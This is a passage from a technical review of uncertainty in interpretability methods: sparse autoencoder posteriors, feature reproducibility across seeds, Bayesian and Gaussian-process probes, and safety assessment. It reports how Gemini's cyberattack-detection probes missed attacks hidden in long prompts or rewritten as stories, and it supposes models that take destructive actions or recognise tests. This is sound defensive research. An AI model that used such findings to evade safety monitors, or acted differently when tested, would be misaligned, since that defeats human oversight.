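An SAE approximates an activation vector h as Dz. The columns of the dictionary D are the feature directions, and the entries of z are the features' strengths, most of which are zero. The standard training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty λR(z), where R(z) is, for example, the sum of the strengths. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, draw on earlier work to interpret this loss probabilistically. Minimising it is equivalent to finding the most probable z given h, assuming that h equals Dz plus Gaussian noise and that z has the prior p(z) ∝ exp(−λR(z)).

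Classical sparse coding solves this problem separately for every h, whereas an SAE amortises it by using one encoder for all h. Unlike a VAE's encoder, this encoder estimates only the posterior's mode.

A model with one feature shows how much this leaves out. Suppose the reading along the feature's direction is h, the noise has variance 1, and the strength z can't be negative and has prior exp(−z). The log posterior is −(h − z)²/2 − z plus a constant, which is highest at z = h − 1, or at 0 if h is below 1. For h = 1, an ideal SAE returns exactly 0, and a reader would conclude that the feature is off. But the posterior is the right half of a standard Gaussian, with mean 0.80 and a 90% interval from 0.06 to 1.96. Under this prior, the probability that the feature is off is zero, and the SAE outputs 0 because it reports the posterior's peak.

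The implied prior also treats the codes of different tokens, or different image patches, as independent. Mencattini and colleagues show that this is wrong for image models, where neighbouring patches have similar activations. Adding a prior that links neighbours improved recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. Even an exact posterior under the usual SAE model would therefore rest on a poor prior, at least for images.

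### Whether a feature is active on this input

A typical SAE encoder applies one linear map and then a simple nonlinear function to each output. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder has a non-zero amortisation gap whenever two or more features can be active together and there are more features than activation dimensions. The gap remains even when there are enough dimensions for a better algorithm to recover every feature's strength. With M dimensions, the linear map can only produce outputs in an M-dimensional space, and a function that acts on each output separately can't correct for that.

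The experiments measured the gap between the SAE encoder and better inference methods on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per input. The score was the average correlation between true and recovered feature strengths, after matching the features. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and optimising the strengths separately for each input did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest, but optimising the strengths with the SAE's own dictionary gave little advantage. A poor dictionary therefore limits what better inference can achieve. The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

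O'Neill and colleagues had no true strengths to compare against for GPT-2, so they scored how well a language model's description of a feature predicted where the feature would activate. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. They say their sparse coding was probably poorly tuned at this scale. Features that are easy to describe are also not necessarily accurate, so this result is weak evidence about the gap.

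*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from feature strengths to probabilities. It proves that when features are either on or off, a single projection of the input can't give the exact probability that a feature is on if its direction partly overlaps with another feature's.

Suppose feature A adds (4, 0) to the activations and feature B adds (2.4, 3.2). Each is on 10% of the time, and the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate. The inputs (2.4, 0) and (2.4, 3.2) have the same projection onto A's direction, but A has a 35% probability of being on for the first input and only 0.2% for the second, which is exactly what B adds. Projecting onto a tilted direction could separate these two inputs, but it would misjudge A when B is clearly absent, because the probability that A is on then depends only on the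 first coordinate.

The proof covers most common SAEs, including those with ReLU encoders and those with a learned threshold for each feature, known as JumpReLU. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature strengths on each input, because whether one feature is kept depends on the strengths of all the others.

### Attempts to give SAEs a posterior

The obvious way to represent uncertainty about a feature's strength is to have the encoder return a Gaussian for it, as in a VAE. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on a one-layer language model, using a dictionary of 2,048 features with 256 active per token. They trained 13 runs for each main comparison.

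Public implementations of the variational SAE fix the variance at 1 and never sample. Baker and Li show that the divergence from the prior is then half the sum of the squared means, so the model is an ordinary TopK SAE with an extra penalty on large activations and provides no information about uncertainty.

When the network learned the variance of its noise and sampled with it, the share of variance explained by the reconstruction fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Removing the divergence term raised it only to 0.35. The noise enters before the TopK step, and its smallest allowed standard deviation was 0.05, while the median gap between the last feature kept and the first one dropped was 0.0001. In one trained model, two passes over the same token shared only about 50 of their 256 selected features, compared with 32 for random selections. This turnover is a side effect of the architecture and doesn't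 represent a posterior over which features are active. The models were small, but the noise is so much larger than the gap that TopK and Gaussian noise seem a bad combination in general.

Baker and Li suggest a prior that puts some probability on exactly zero, such as a spike-and-slab prior. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (Solomon, Leburu and Chung, 2026) uses one. Its encoder gives each latent variable a probability of being active and a Gaussian for its value if it is. In the one-feature model, suppose the feature is off 95% of the time and otherwise has a Gaussian strength with variance 9. A reading of 3 then gives a 49% probability that the feature is on and, if it is, a strength of 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.95. The standard SAE would give a strength of 2 with no error estimate. A feature report should include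 both the probability and the strength with its standard deviation, but Solomon and colleagues tested their method on medical tomography, heat flow and filling in missing parts of images, not on language models.

Vafaii and colleagues came closest to a posterior for language-model features. Their model, BeFOND, has no encoder and instead repeatedly updates a probability for every feature on each input, with active features suppressing others that overlap with them. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, with 524,000 features, BeFOND's best single feature for a concept classified texts with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best SAE trained on the same amount of data. On a test of changing one attribute without disturbing others, BeFOND scored 0.827 and the best such SAE scored 0.748.

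A more conventional variational model scored only 0.685 on that test. It used the same kind of iterative inference but learned its dictionary with a standard optimiser, so much of BeFOND's advantage seems to come from how it learns the dictionary.

These tests measure whether the features are useful, not whether the probabilities are calibrated, which there is reason to doubt. BeFOND uses a mean-field approximation, so if two features have almost the same direction and exactly one of them is on, it will tend to assign near certainty to one, although each has a 50% probability of being on. BeFOND also treats features as either on or off, so it gives no interval for their strength. Vafaii and colleagues already use a synthetic benchmark with known activations, which would make it straightforward to check how often features with a stated probability of 80% are actually active.

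### Whether another dictionary contains the feature

All of these methods still learn a single dictionary, and which one they learn depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They matched the features one to one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

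Additional runs help only slowly. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court case citations, and its closest counterpart in a second dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists this instability among the known failure modes of SAEs.

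An analyst can't judge from an average overlap whether to trust a particular feature. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the probability that each feature reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and took one as the anchor. For each anchor feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the anchor feature.

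The average rate was about 0.75, but the average hides a split. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. (The average is much higher than the overlaps of Paulo and Belrose, who used different models and larger dictionaries and also required the encoder directions to match.)

The stable features carry most of the signal. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), but the damage was still much smaller. Unstable features also tend to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable features.

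As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable, which makes stability a more convincing measure. Automatic explanations could still score well, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a feature is reproducible. Stability is also limited, because 96 runs of one training method can all produce the same error.

The type of SAE matters about as much as any other factor. The table compares dictionaries of equal size, each with about 60 active features per token.

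| SAE type | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

### Subspaces that recur when features do not

An unstable feature can still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one run occupy fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and that the main directions they span approximate those of other runs well. Different runs seem to cover the same region of activation space but divide it up differently.

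Suppose one run has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional subspace, and another has features along (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets are orthogonal and span the same subspace, but no cosine similarity between them exceeds 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 all three features count as missing. For the activation (3, 3, 0), the feature strengths are 3, 3 and 0 in the first run and 1, 4 and 1 in the second. The squared strengths add up to 18 in both. The data don't determine the individual strengths here, but they do determine the size of the activation within the subspace, so an analyst can report that instead.

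A synthetic experiment confirmed that this mechanism is enough to produce instability. The experiment used 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

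### More data, weight penalties and pooling

More training data makes features more reproducible, but only up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's with 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction does not show that the features have stabilized.

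These percentages may make the small runs look more consistent than they are. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely among tens of thousands of features unless the runs had the same starting weights. Even unlimited data does not seem to eliminate unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. This is consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees matching features only if the best dictionary is unique up to reordering and training finds it.

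A penalty on the squared weights, which amounts to a Gaussian prior on them, makes the problem better determined. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added this penalty to TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M. Among live features, the share that matched strictly across three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%, but the penalty left about 90% of the dictionary dead. In the model they examined most closely, only 1,699 of 16,384 features stayed live, so the number of shared features rose only from at most 330 or so to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have much the same effect, but they didn't test this.

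Pooling takes more compute but loses less explained variance. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained an SAE starting from those features. The resulting SAE had many more stable features than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance.

### Controlling false discoveries

Analysts often look for features related to a label, such as whether a film review is positive. With thousands of candidates, some will seem related by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a statistical method called knockoffs, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. It works as follows:

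1. For each feature, generate a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no additional information about the label.
2. Fit one classifier to the real and fake features together.
3. Compute W, the size of the real feature's coefficient minus the size of its copy's.
4. Choose the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) divided by the number with W ≥ t is at most the target rate, and select the features with W ≥ t.

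If a feature is irrelevant, the classifier is as likely to rely more on the copy as on the original, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have strongly positive values.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of an SAE on Pythia 70M against the sentiment of 4,096 film reviews. With a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W at or below the negative of the threshold.

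The paper overstates what this implies. The 10% is an average over repeated analyses, so the share of errors among these 129 could be higher. The 383 unselected features aren't necessarily noise, because the method may have lacked the power to detect them, or they may duplicate information in other features. The guarantee also requires knowing the distribution of the features, and Enkhbayar treats them as Gaussian, which is a poor description of activations that are often exactly zero. Most importantly for retraining, the test takes the dictionary as given, and a feature strongly related to sentiment in this SAE can be absent from a retrained one.

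### Why a set of seeds is not a posterior

It is tempting to treat 96 SAEs as 96 posterior samples of the dictionary. They lack three things that a posterior requires.

The sparsity penalty in the usual sparse autoencoder loss implies a prior for the feature strengths, but the prior is incomplete because the loss has no term for how plausible a dictionary is. The likelihood is also incomplete because training never determines the noise variance. Multiplying the whole loss by 10 leaves the best dictionary unchanged but makes the implied posterior much narrower.

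A count of matching runs also uses the wrong weights. It weights every run equally, as a deep ensemble does, but the posterior would not. Gerasimov and colleagues trained each SAE on a billion tokens. If one dictionary gave each token a log probability density only 0.0001 higher than another's, and the tokens were independent, the total difference would be 100,000, and the posterior would give the second dictionary almost no weight. Such confidence is a drawback if the model is wrong, as in the example that Yao and colleagues used to motivate stacking.

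The spread across seeds instead shows what this training procedure tends to find. Like Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues kept the order of the data fixed, so the spread in their results comes only from the starting weights. Training on different text would probably increase it. A reappearance rate is best understood as an ordinary frequency with a clear meaning and its own statistical error.

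### Reporting a feature from a few runs

Suppose an analyst finds a feature, trains 10 more SAEs, and finds a match in 8 of them. If the runs are independent and each has probability p of containing a match, the likelihood is proportional to p⁸(1 − p)². With a uniform prior on p, the posterior is a Beta(9, 3) distribution, with mean 0.75 and a 90% interval from 0.53 to 0.92. The same calculation for other counts gives:

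| Comparison runs | Runs with a match | 90% interval for the reappearance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.53 to 0.92 |
| 95 | 76 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.76 to 0.995 |
| 95 | 95 | 0.97 to 0.999 |

Ten runs are enough to identify a feature that rarely reappears, but not to show that a feature is stable. To be 95% sure that the rate exceeds 0.95, the analyst would need a match in all 58 of 58 runs. The uniform prior is a little unrealistic, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that most rates lie near 0 or 1. An analyst who already has rates for many features of the same kind of SAE could use their distribution as the prior.

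The analyst should report the feature's activity on the input separately. If 6 of the 8 matching features are active on it, the analyst can write: "A matching feature appeared in 8 of 10 retrained dictionaries (90% interval for the rate: 0.53 to 0.92) and was active on this input in 6 of those 8." Multiplying the two fractions would hide the difference between a feature that is missing from a dictionary and one that is present but inactive. The fraction 6/8 is also not a calibrated probability that the feature is active, because all eight encoders may have the same amortisation gap.

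The report should also state the similarity threshold, the type of SAE and the dictionary size. Raising the threshold above 0.7 lowers the match rates for every type of SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, so a result of 8 matches out of 10 is hard to interpret without the threshold.

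## Uncertainty from probes on a model's activations

Probes are the easiest way to get an exact or nearly exact posterior for something inside a network. Researchers choose the property in advance and label examples of it, so a probe has no dictionary to learn, unlike a sparse autoencoder. The network stays fixed and its activations are known, so the only unknowns are the probe's intercept and its weights, one for each activation coordinate. Reordering these weights or flipping their signs changes the predictions, so a probe doesn't have the symmetries of a whole network.

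### Bayesian logistic regression on activations

A linear probe multiplies the activations a by weights w and converts the resulting score into a probability:

p(y = 1 | a, w) = σ(w · a), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

Here y = 1 means the property is present, and the intercept is the weight of an extra coordinate that always equals 1. The Bayesian version puts a Gaussian prior on w. Its log posterior is concave, as Chopin and Ridgway (2015) explain in *Leave Pima Indians alone*, so it has no second peak for a sampling chain to miss. An ordinary probe trained with a penalty on squared weights uses the weights at the single peak. Some penalty or prior is necessary because, with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred labels, a plane can usually separate the positive and negative examples perfectly, and scaling up the separating weights then always improves the fit.

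The Bayesian probe averages its predictions over the whole posterior. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the score has mean m = μ · a and variance v = aᵀΣa, and the average probability is approximately

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Suppose a probe reads two coordinates. In the training data, the first ranges from about −2 to 2 and the second stays close to 0. In the posterior, the first weight has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the second has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated.

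| Activation | Ordinary probe | Bayesian probe |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 88% | 87% |
| (1, 4) | 98% | 69% |
| (1, 10) | 99.9% | 64% |

As the activation moves away from the training data, the ordinary probe grows more confident. The Bayesian probability falls towards 50% but levels off at about 60%, because far from the data the mean score and its standard deviation grow in proportion. The activation (10, 0) is also far outside the training range, but the Bayesian probe gives it a probability above 99% because the data determine the first weight well.

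*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves a general version of this result. As an input to an ordinary ReLU classifier is scaled up, the classifier's confidence approaches 100%. With a Gaussian distribution over just the last layer's weights, the limit is at most σ(‖μ‖/√(πλ/8)), where λ is the smallest posterior variance in any direction. This bound can be weak, and in the example above it is 99.9%. The paper also shows that, under the approximation above, averaging never moves a probability across 50%, so a probe that raises an alarm at 50% flags the same inputs with or without averaging.

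### Sampling, Laplace and mean-field at probe size

Chopin and Ridgway compared methods on data sets with 3 to 52 coefficients. Expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian by matching means and variances one observation at a time, was almost instant and had negligible error. The Laplace approximation was less accurate, sometimes much less. Importance sampling, which draws from such a Gaussian and reweights the draws, was more efficient than every MCMC method they tried. With 61 to 180 coefficients, importance sampling broke down and MCMC was again competitive.

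Activations in language models have thousands of coordinates. In the closest comparison at that size, *Scalable and Accurate Variational Bayes for High-Dimensional Binary Regression Models* (Fasano, Durante and Zanella, 2019), early Alzheimer's disease was predicted from 9,036 variables using labelled data from 300 people. The model replaces σ with the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, which allows independent draws from the exact posterior. The error in the table is the sum of the negative log probabilities given to the true labels of 33 other people.

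| Method | Minutes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | More than 360 | Not available |
| Independent draws from the exact posterior | 92 | 14.58 |
| Mean-field | 0.06 | 22.31 |
| Partially factorised | 0.06 | 14.62 |

Giving everyone a probability of 50% would score 22.87, so the mean-field approximation was hardly better than guessing. This approximation keeps the correlations between weights, but it adds an auxiliary score for each label and treats those scores as independent of the weights. Its mean therefore equals the posterior's peak, which can be far from the posterior mean when there are more coordinates than labels.

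A single label is enough to show the effect. Suppose an activation has a positive label, and the prior gives its score a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The posterior for the score is lopsided, with its peak at 2.4 and its mean at 7.9. For a second activation of the same length, at an angle of 60° to the first, the exact posterior gives a 66% probability of a positive label. Mean-field and Laplace both centre on the peak and give only 55%. Fasano and colleagues warn against Laplace in this setting because it centres on the peak.

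Their partially factorised method lets the weights depend on the auxiliary scores. They prove that its approximation approaches the exact posterior as the number of coordinates grows while the number of labels stays fixed. It is the best choice here for a probe with many more coordinates than labels, since exact draws become impractical beyond a few hundred labels.

An approximate posterior doesn't always improve on a simple correction. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) compared probes on frozen features from DINOv3, a family of image models. On photographs of pets, an ordinary linear probe with a fitted temperature, which divides every score by the same constant, had an average negative log probability of 0.214. A variational probe trained by gradient descent did slightly worse, at 0.217. A third probe, which updates a Gaussian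 posterior batch by batch, reached 0.171 and was also 1.7 percentage points more accurate. Its uncertainty correction can't change the predicted class, so this gain in accuracy came from better mean weights.

### Gaussian process probes

A probability of 50% can mean that a label is inherently ambiguous or that the probe has seen too few relevant examples. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, designed a probe that distinguishes the two. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. The probe works as follows:

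1. At every activation, the probability g of a positive label has a Beta(ε, ε) prior. The experiments used ε = 0.1, which puts most of the prior near 0 and 1.
2. A positive label changes this to Beta(ε + s, ε) at that activation, and a negative label to Beta(ε, ε + s). The strength s was 5.
3. The method writes g as σ(f_α − f_β) and approximates the Beta distributions by giving f_α and f_β Gaussian distributions. A Gaussian process for each function then spreads the effect of every label to similar activations.

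The method measures the similarity of two activations by adding a coordinate of 1 to each and taking the cosine of the angle between them. This makes f_α and f_β linear in the normalised activations, so the method is a Bayesian linear probe whose posterior can be computed in closed form, without sampling.

Their formulas separate the two kinds of uncertainty. With no labels, g has a median of 50% and a 90% interval from 3% to 97%. After one positive and one negative label for the same activation, the median is still 50%, but the interval narrows to 29–71%. After ten of each, the interval is 43–57%, which means the label itself is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues summarise this with two numbers. "Episteme" rises as the distribution of g becomes more concentrated, and "alea" is the randomness expected in the label even if g were known.

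Both numbers need to accompany the probability. In one illustration, the probe gave a 57% probability that an olive is a fruit, with an episteme of 2.3, and a 91% probability for a made-up concept, with an episteme of only 0.49. Someone who saw only the probabilities would wrongly think the second judgement was firmer.

Most of the experiments used computer-generated images of coloured shapes. The probe ranked examples about as well as ordinary linear probes, in some tasks with as few as 10 labels. To make a concept ambiguous, Wang and colleagues randomly changed some positive labels to negative. The probe's probabilities tracked the true rates much better than those from 100 logistic probes trained on resampled data. When half of the positive labels had been changed, the logistic probes gave extreme probabilities with eight or more labels.

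The Gaussian process probe also detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best specialised methods, but those images were random noise, an easy test. The normalisation also weakens detection. The probe raises no warning for an activation ten times as long as usual if its direction is familiar, because normalising makes it almost the same as an ordinary one. These experiments measured ranking and correlation, so they don't show whether the probe's intervals have their stated coverage.

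### Concept directions and answer confidence

Later work has examined other sources of error in probes. A concept activation vector is the direction of a linear probe that separates examples of a concept from randomly chosen examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the vector's variance falls roughly as 1/N with the number N of random examples, so quadrupling N roughly halves the standard deviation. This result doesn't cover variation from the choice of concept examples. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) treats the measured strength of each concept as noisy and computes a closed-form posterior for how much each concept contributes to a model's output.

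Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, use Bayesian regression to estimate whether a language model's answer is right. For each neuron, they fit one regression to questions the model answered correctly and another to those it answered incorrectly. Each regression uses the activations in one layer to predict how the neuron's activation changes from that layer to the next. For a new question, they compare how probable the observed activations are under the two regressions, and a sparse linear model combines these comparisons across neurons.

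They trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and tested on about 14,000. The table shows how well the best version of each method separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. The results in the last two columns also use the output probability.

| Model | Output probability alone | With raw activations | With Bayesian regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8089 | 0.8112 | 0.8119 |
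| Qwen3 8B | 0.6498 | 0.8289 | 0.8291 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.7905 | 0.7947 | 0.7956 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.7430 | 0.7694 | 0.7700 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from using activations. The Bayesian regressions add less than 0.001 for every model, which is within the variation between training folds. Dakhmouche and colleagues report larger gains on open-ended questions, but for those they used a sparse probe on the activations without the regressions.

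Researchers often call this kind of method probe-based uncertainty estimation, which *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) defines as predicting from internal states whether a response is correct or factual. Like the confidence direction of Kumaran and colleagues, these probes measure uncertainty about the answer, not about a feature's value. The noise term in the regressions isn't uncertainty about a feature either, because it is whatever a linear prediction from the previous layer misses.

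### The Gemini probes and longer inputs

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the probes' development on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes cost little to run because the model already computes the activations. The best ones made about as few errors as a language model prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

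Long inputs were the main difficulty. The researchers trained the probes only on shorter prompts, except in the last row of the table. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding a request with computer code.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
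| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of the highest token scores from 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

An attack of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of an average over 900,000 tokens, so the linear probe can't detect it. Taking the highest token score finds the attack, but some token in a very long harmless text is likely to score high too. Averaging over short windows avoids both problems, and Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that does this for further tests. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

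A posterior over the linear probe's weights would probably not have exposed the failure. The average activation of a long prompt resembles that of the ordinary code in the training data, so a Bayesian probe would also have assigned a high probability to there being no attack. The probe failed because it averaged over tokens, and a posterior over its weights does not include uncertainty about that choice.

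The researchers reported a separate error rate for each of nine test sets and combined these into a weighted error that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The attention-weighted probe trained on short prompts had a weighted error of 3.53%, better than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used as a classifier. Yet this probe missed 88% of long attacks, which can be seen only in the separate rates.

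To measure the effect of chance in training, the researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starts and resampled the results. The selected probe beat the attention-weighted one in more than 99.6% of resamples, but beat a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, in only 51%. These percentages do not measure how well the probe handles new kinds of input. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story.

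Kramár and colleagues also had a language model classify prompts with intermediate probe scores. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the combination had a lower estimated error than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. But attacks with very low probe scores are never passed on, and the linear probe failed on long prompts by giving attacks such scores.

Other probes also become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for answer correctness can tolerate small shifts in the data but degrade quickly under larger ones. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested a standard method for setting the alarm threshold of a probe that predicts robot failures. The method met the intended false-alarm rate in 57–71% of runs on familiar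 tasks, but in at most 21% of runs on new ones.

### Numerical variation in probe scores

A probe's score can vary slightly between runs, even with the same model and prompt. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps can affect the result, and the batch size (the number of prompts processed together) can change that order. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effects with 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three open language models. He trained each probe under one batch size and numerical precision, then applied it under others.

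Rounding changed only 0.076% of verdicts when the probe read the end of the prompt. When the model ran in 32-bit precision and only the batch size varied, none of 201,960 verdicts changed, including those on generated text. At lower precision, rounding sometimes changed which of two nearly tied words the model chose next, and the runs then produced different text. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs. The rate was 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched and 12.9% where they didn't.

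Most of this did not show up in accuracy. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points on average, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancelled out. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example. For a probe on generated text, an analyst can also save the text and rerun the model on it under fixed settings before reading the score.

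These tasks were fairly easy, and the batches contained at most 16 prompts. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they operate at low false-alarm rates on harder examples. He also trained each probe only once, so the results don't show how numerical variation compares with variation from retraining.

### What a posterior over probe weights takes as given

More labels narrow the posterior even if the labels are misleading. If every deceptive example in the training data is longer than every honest one, a probe may learn to detect length, and more examples of the same kind will only narrow the posterior over its weights.

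A linear probe can also make a modelling error look like noise. Suppose a property is present exactly when two activation coordinates have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. The best linear weights are then zero. As labels accumulate, the posterior over the weights narrows around zero, and the probe predicts 50% everywhere with increasing certainty. A Gaussian process probe with the cosine measure would indicate that the concept is ambiguous, even though the sign of the product of the two coordinates determines the property.

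The posterior also depends on the choice of layer. A probe on an early layer can have a narrow posterior showing that the property is hard to read there, even when a later layer encodes it clearly. Averaging over layers would require a separate probe for each layer and a rule for weighting them.

A probe may accurately read a property that plays no part in the model's behaviour. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that activations are computed from the input, so they can't contain information about a label that the full input lacks. Good performance on held-out examples shows that the information is accessible at the probed layer, but it is not evidence of hidden intent.

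Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tested whether a model uses the features that can be read from its activations. They looked for sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B that were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones, and excluded those that also tracked uncertainty. They set 137 of these features to zero, one at a time. Accuracy hardly changed for 68% of them, and the average change was −0.03 percentage points. Removing a single feature that tracked only uncertainty reduced accuracy by up to 10.2 points.

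This is good evidence that a feature can track errors without contributing much to them, but removing one feature at a time can miss a role that several features share. The category is also fragile, since only 7.5% of the features stayed in it when Patel and colleagues divided confident from uncertain answers at the median instead of comparing the extremes. Still, testing whether the model uses a feature requires an intervention of this kind, or steering like that in the abstention experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, rather than more labels and activations.

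## Using feature uncertainty in a safety assessment

Suppose a feature becomes strong shortly before a model takes a destructive action. On a set of test tasks, the 90% posterior interval for the feature's strength lies well below the level seen before such an action, and the developer wants to conclude that the model is safe to release. This conclusion depends on five further claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What breaks it |
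|---|---|---|
| The data determine the reported quantity | A proof, or the same value under every equivalent setting of the weights | An unknown sign or scale |
| The computed posterior is accurate | Agreement between widely scattered chains, or simulation-based calibration | A peak that every chain missed, or a variational fit that is too narrow |
| Intervals contain the truth as often as stated | Known answers for relevant inputs | Too few labels, or a model error that unlabelled data can't reveal |
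| Inputs in use resemble the test inputs | Records of real use or a realistic simulation, with new checks after release | Longer inputs, new kinds of task, or a model that recognises tests |
| The feature bears on the harm | Interventions on the feature that change the harmful behaviour | Another route to the same harm |

The width of the interval does not reflect doubt about these five claims. If an assessor gives each claim a 95% chance of being true, their chances of being false add up to 25%, so the probability that all five are true is at least 75%. If the claims are independent, that probability is 77%.

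The last claim is harder to support when the feature is absent than when it is present. Suppose a model takes 10% of its harmful actions with the feature off, and the feature is off most of the time. Even complete certainty that the feature is off then lowers the estimated probability of harm by only a factor of about ten. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Part of the problem is that feature descriptions are incomplete. For example, they omit the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda for bounding the influence of such discarded detail with methods from statistical physics, but the bounds don't exist yet.

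### An alarm for a rare condition

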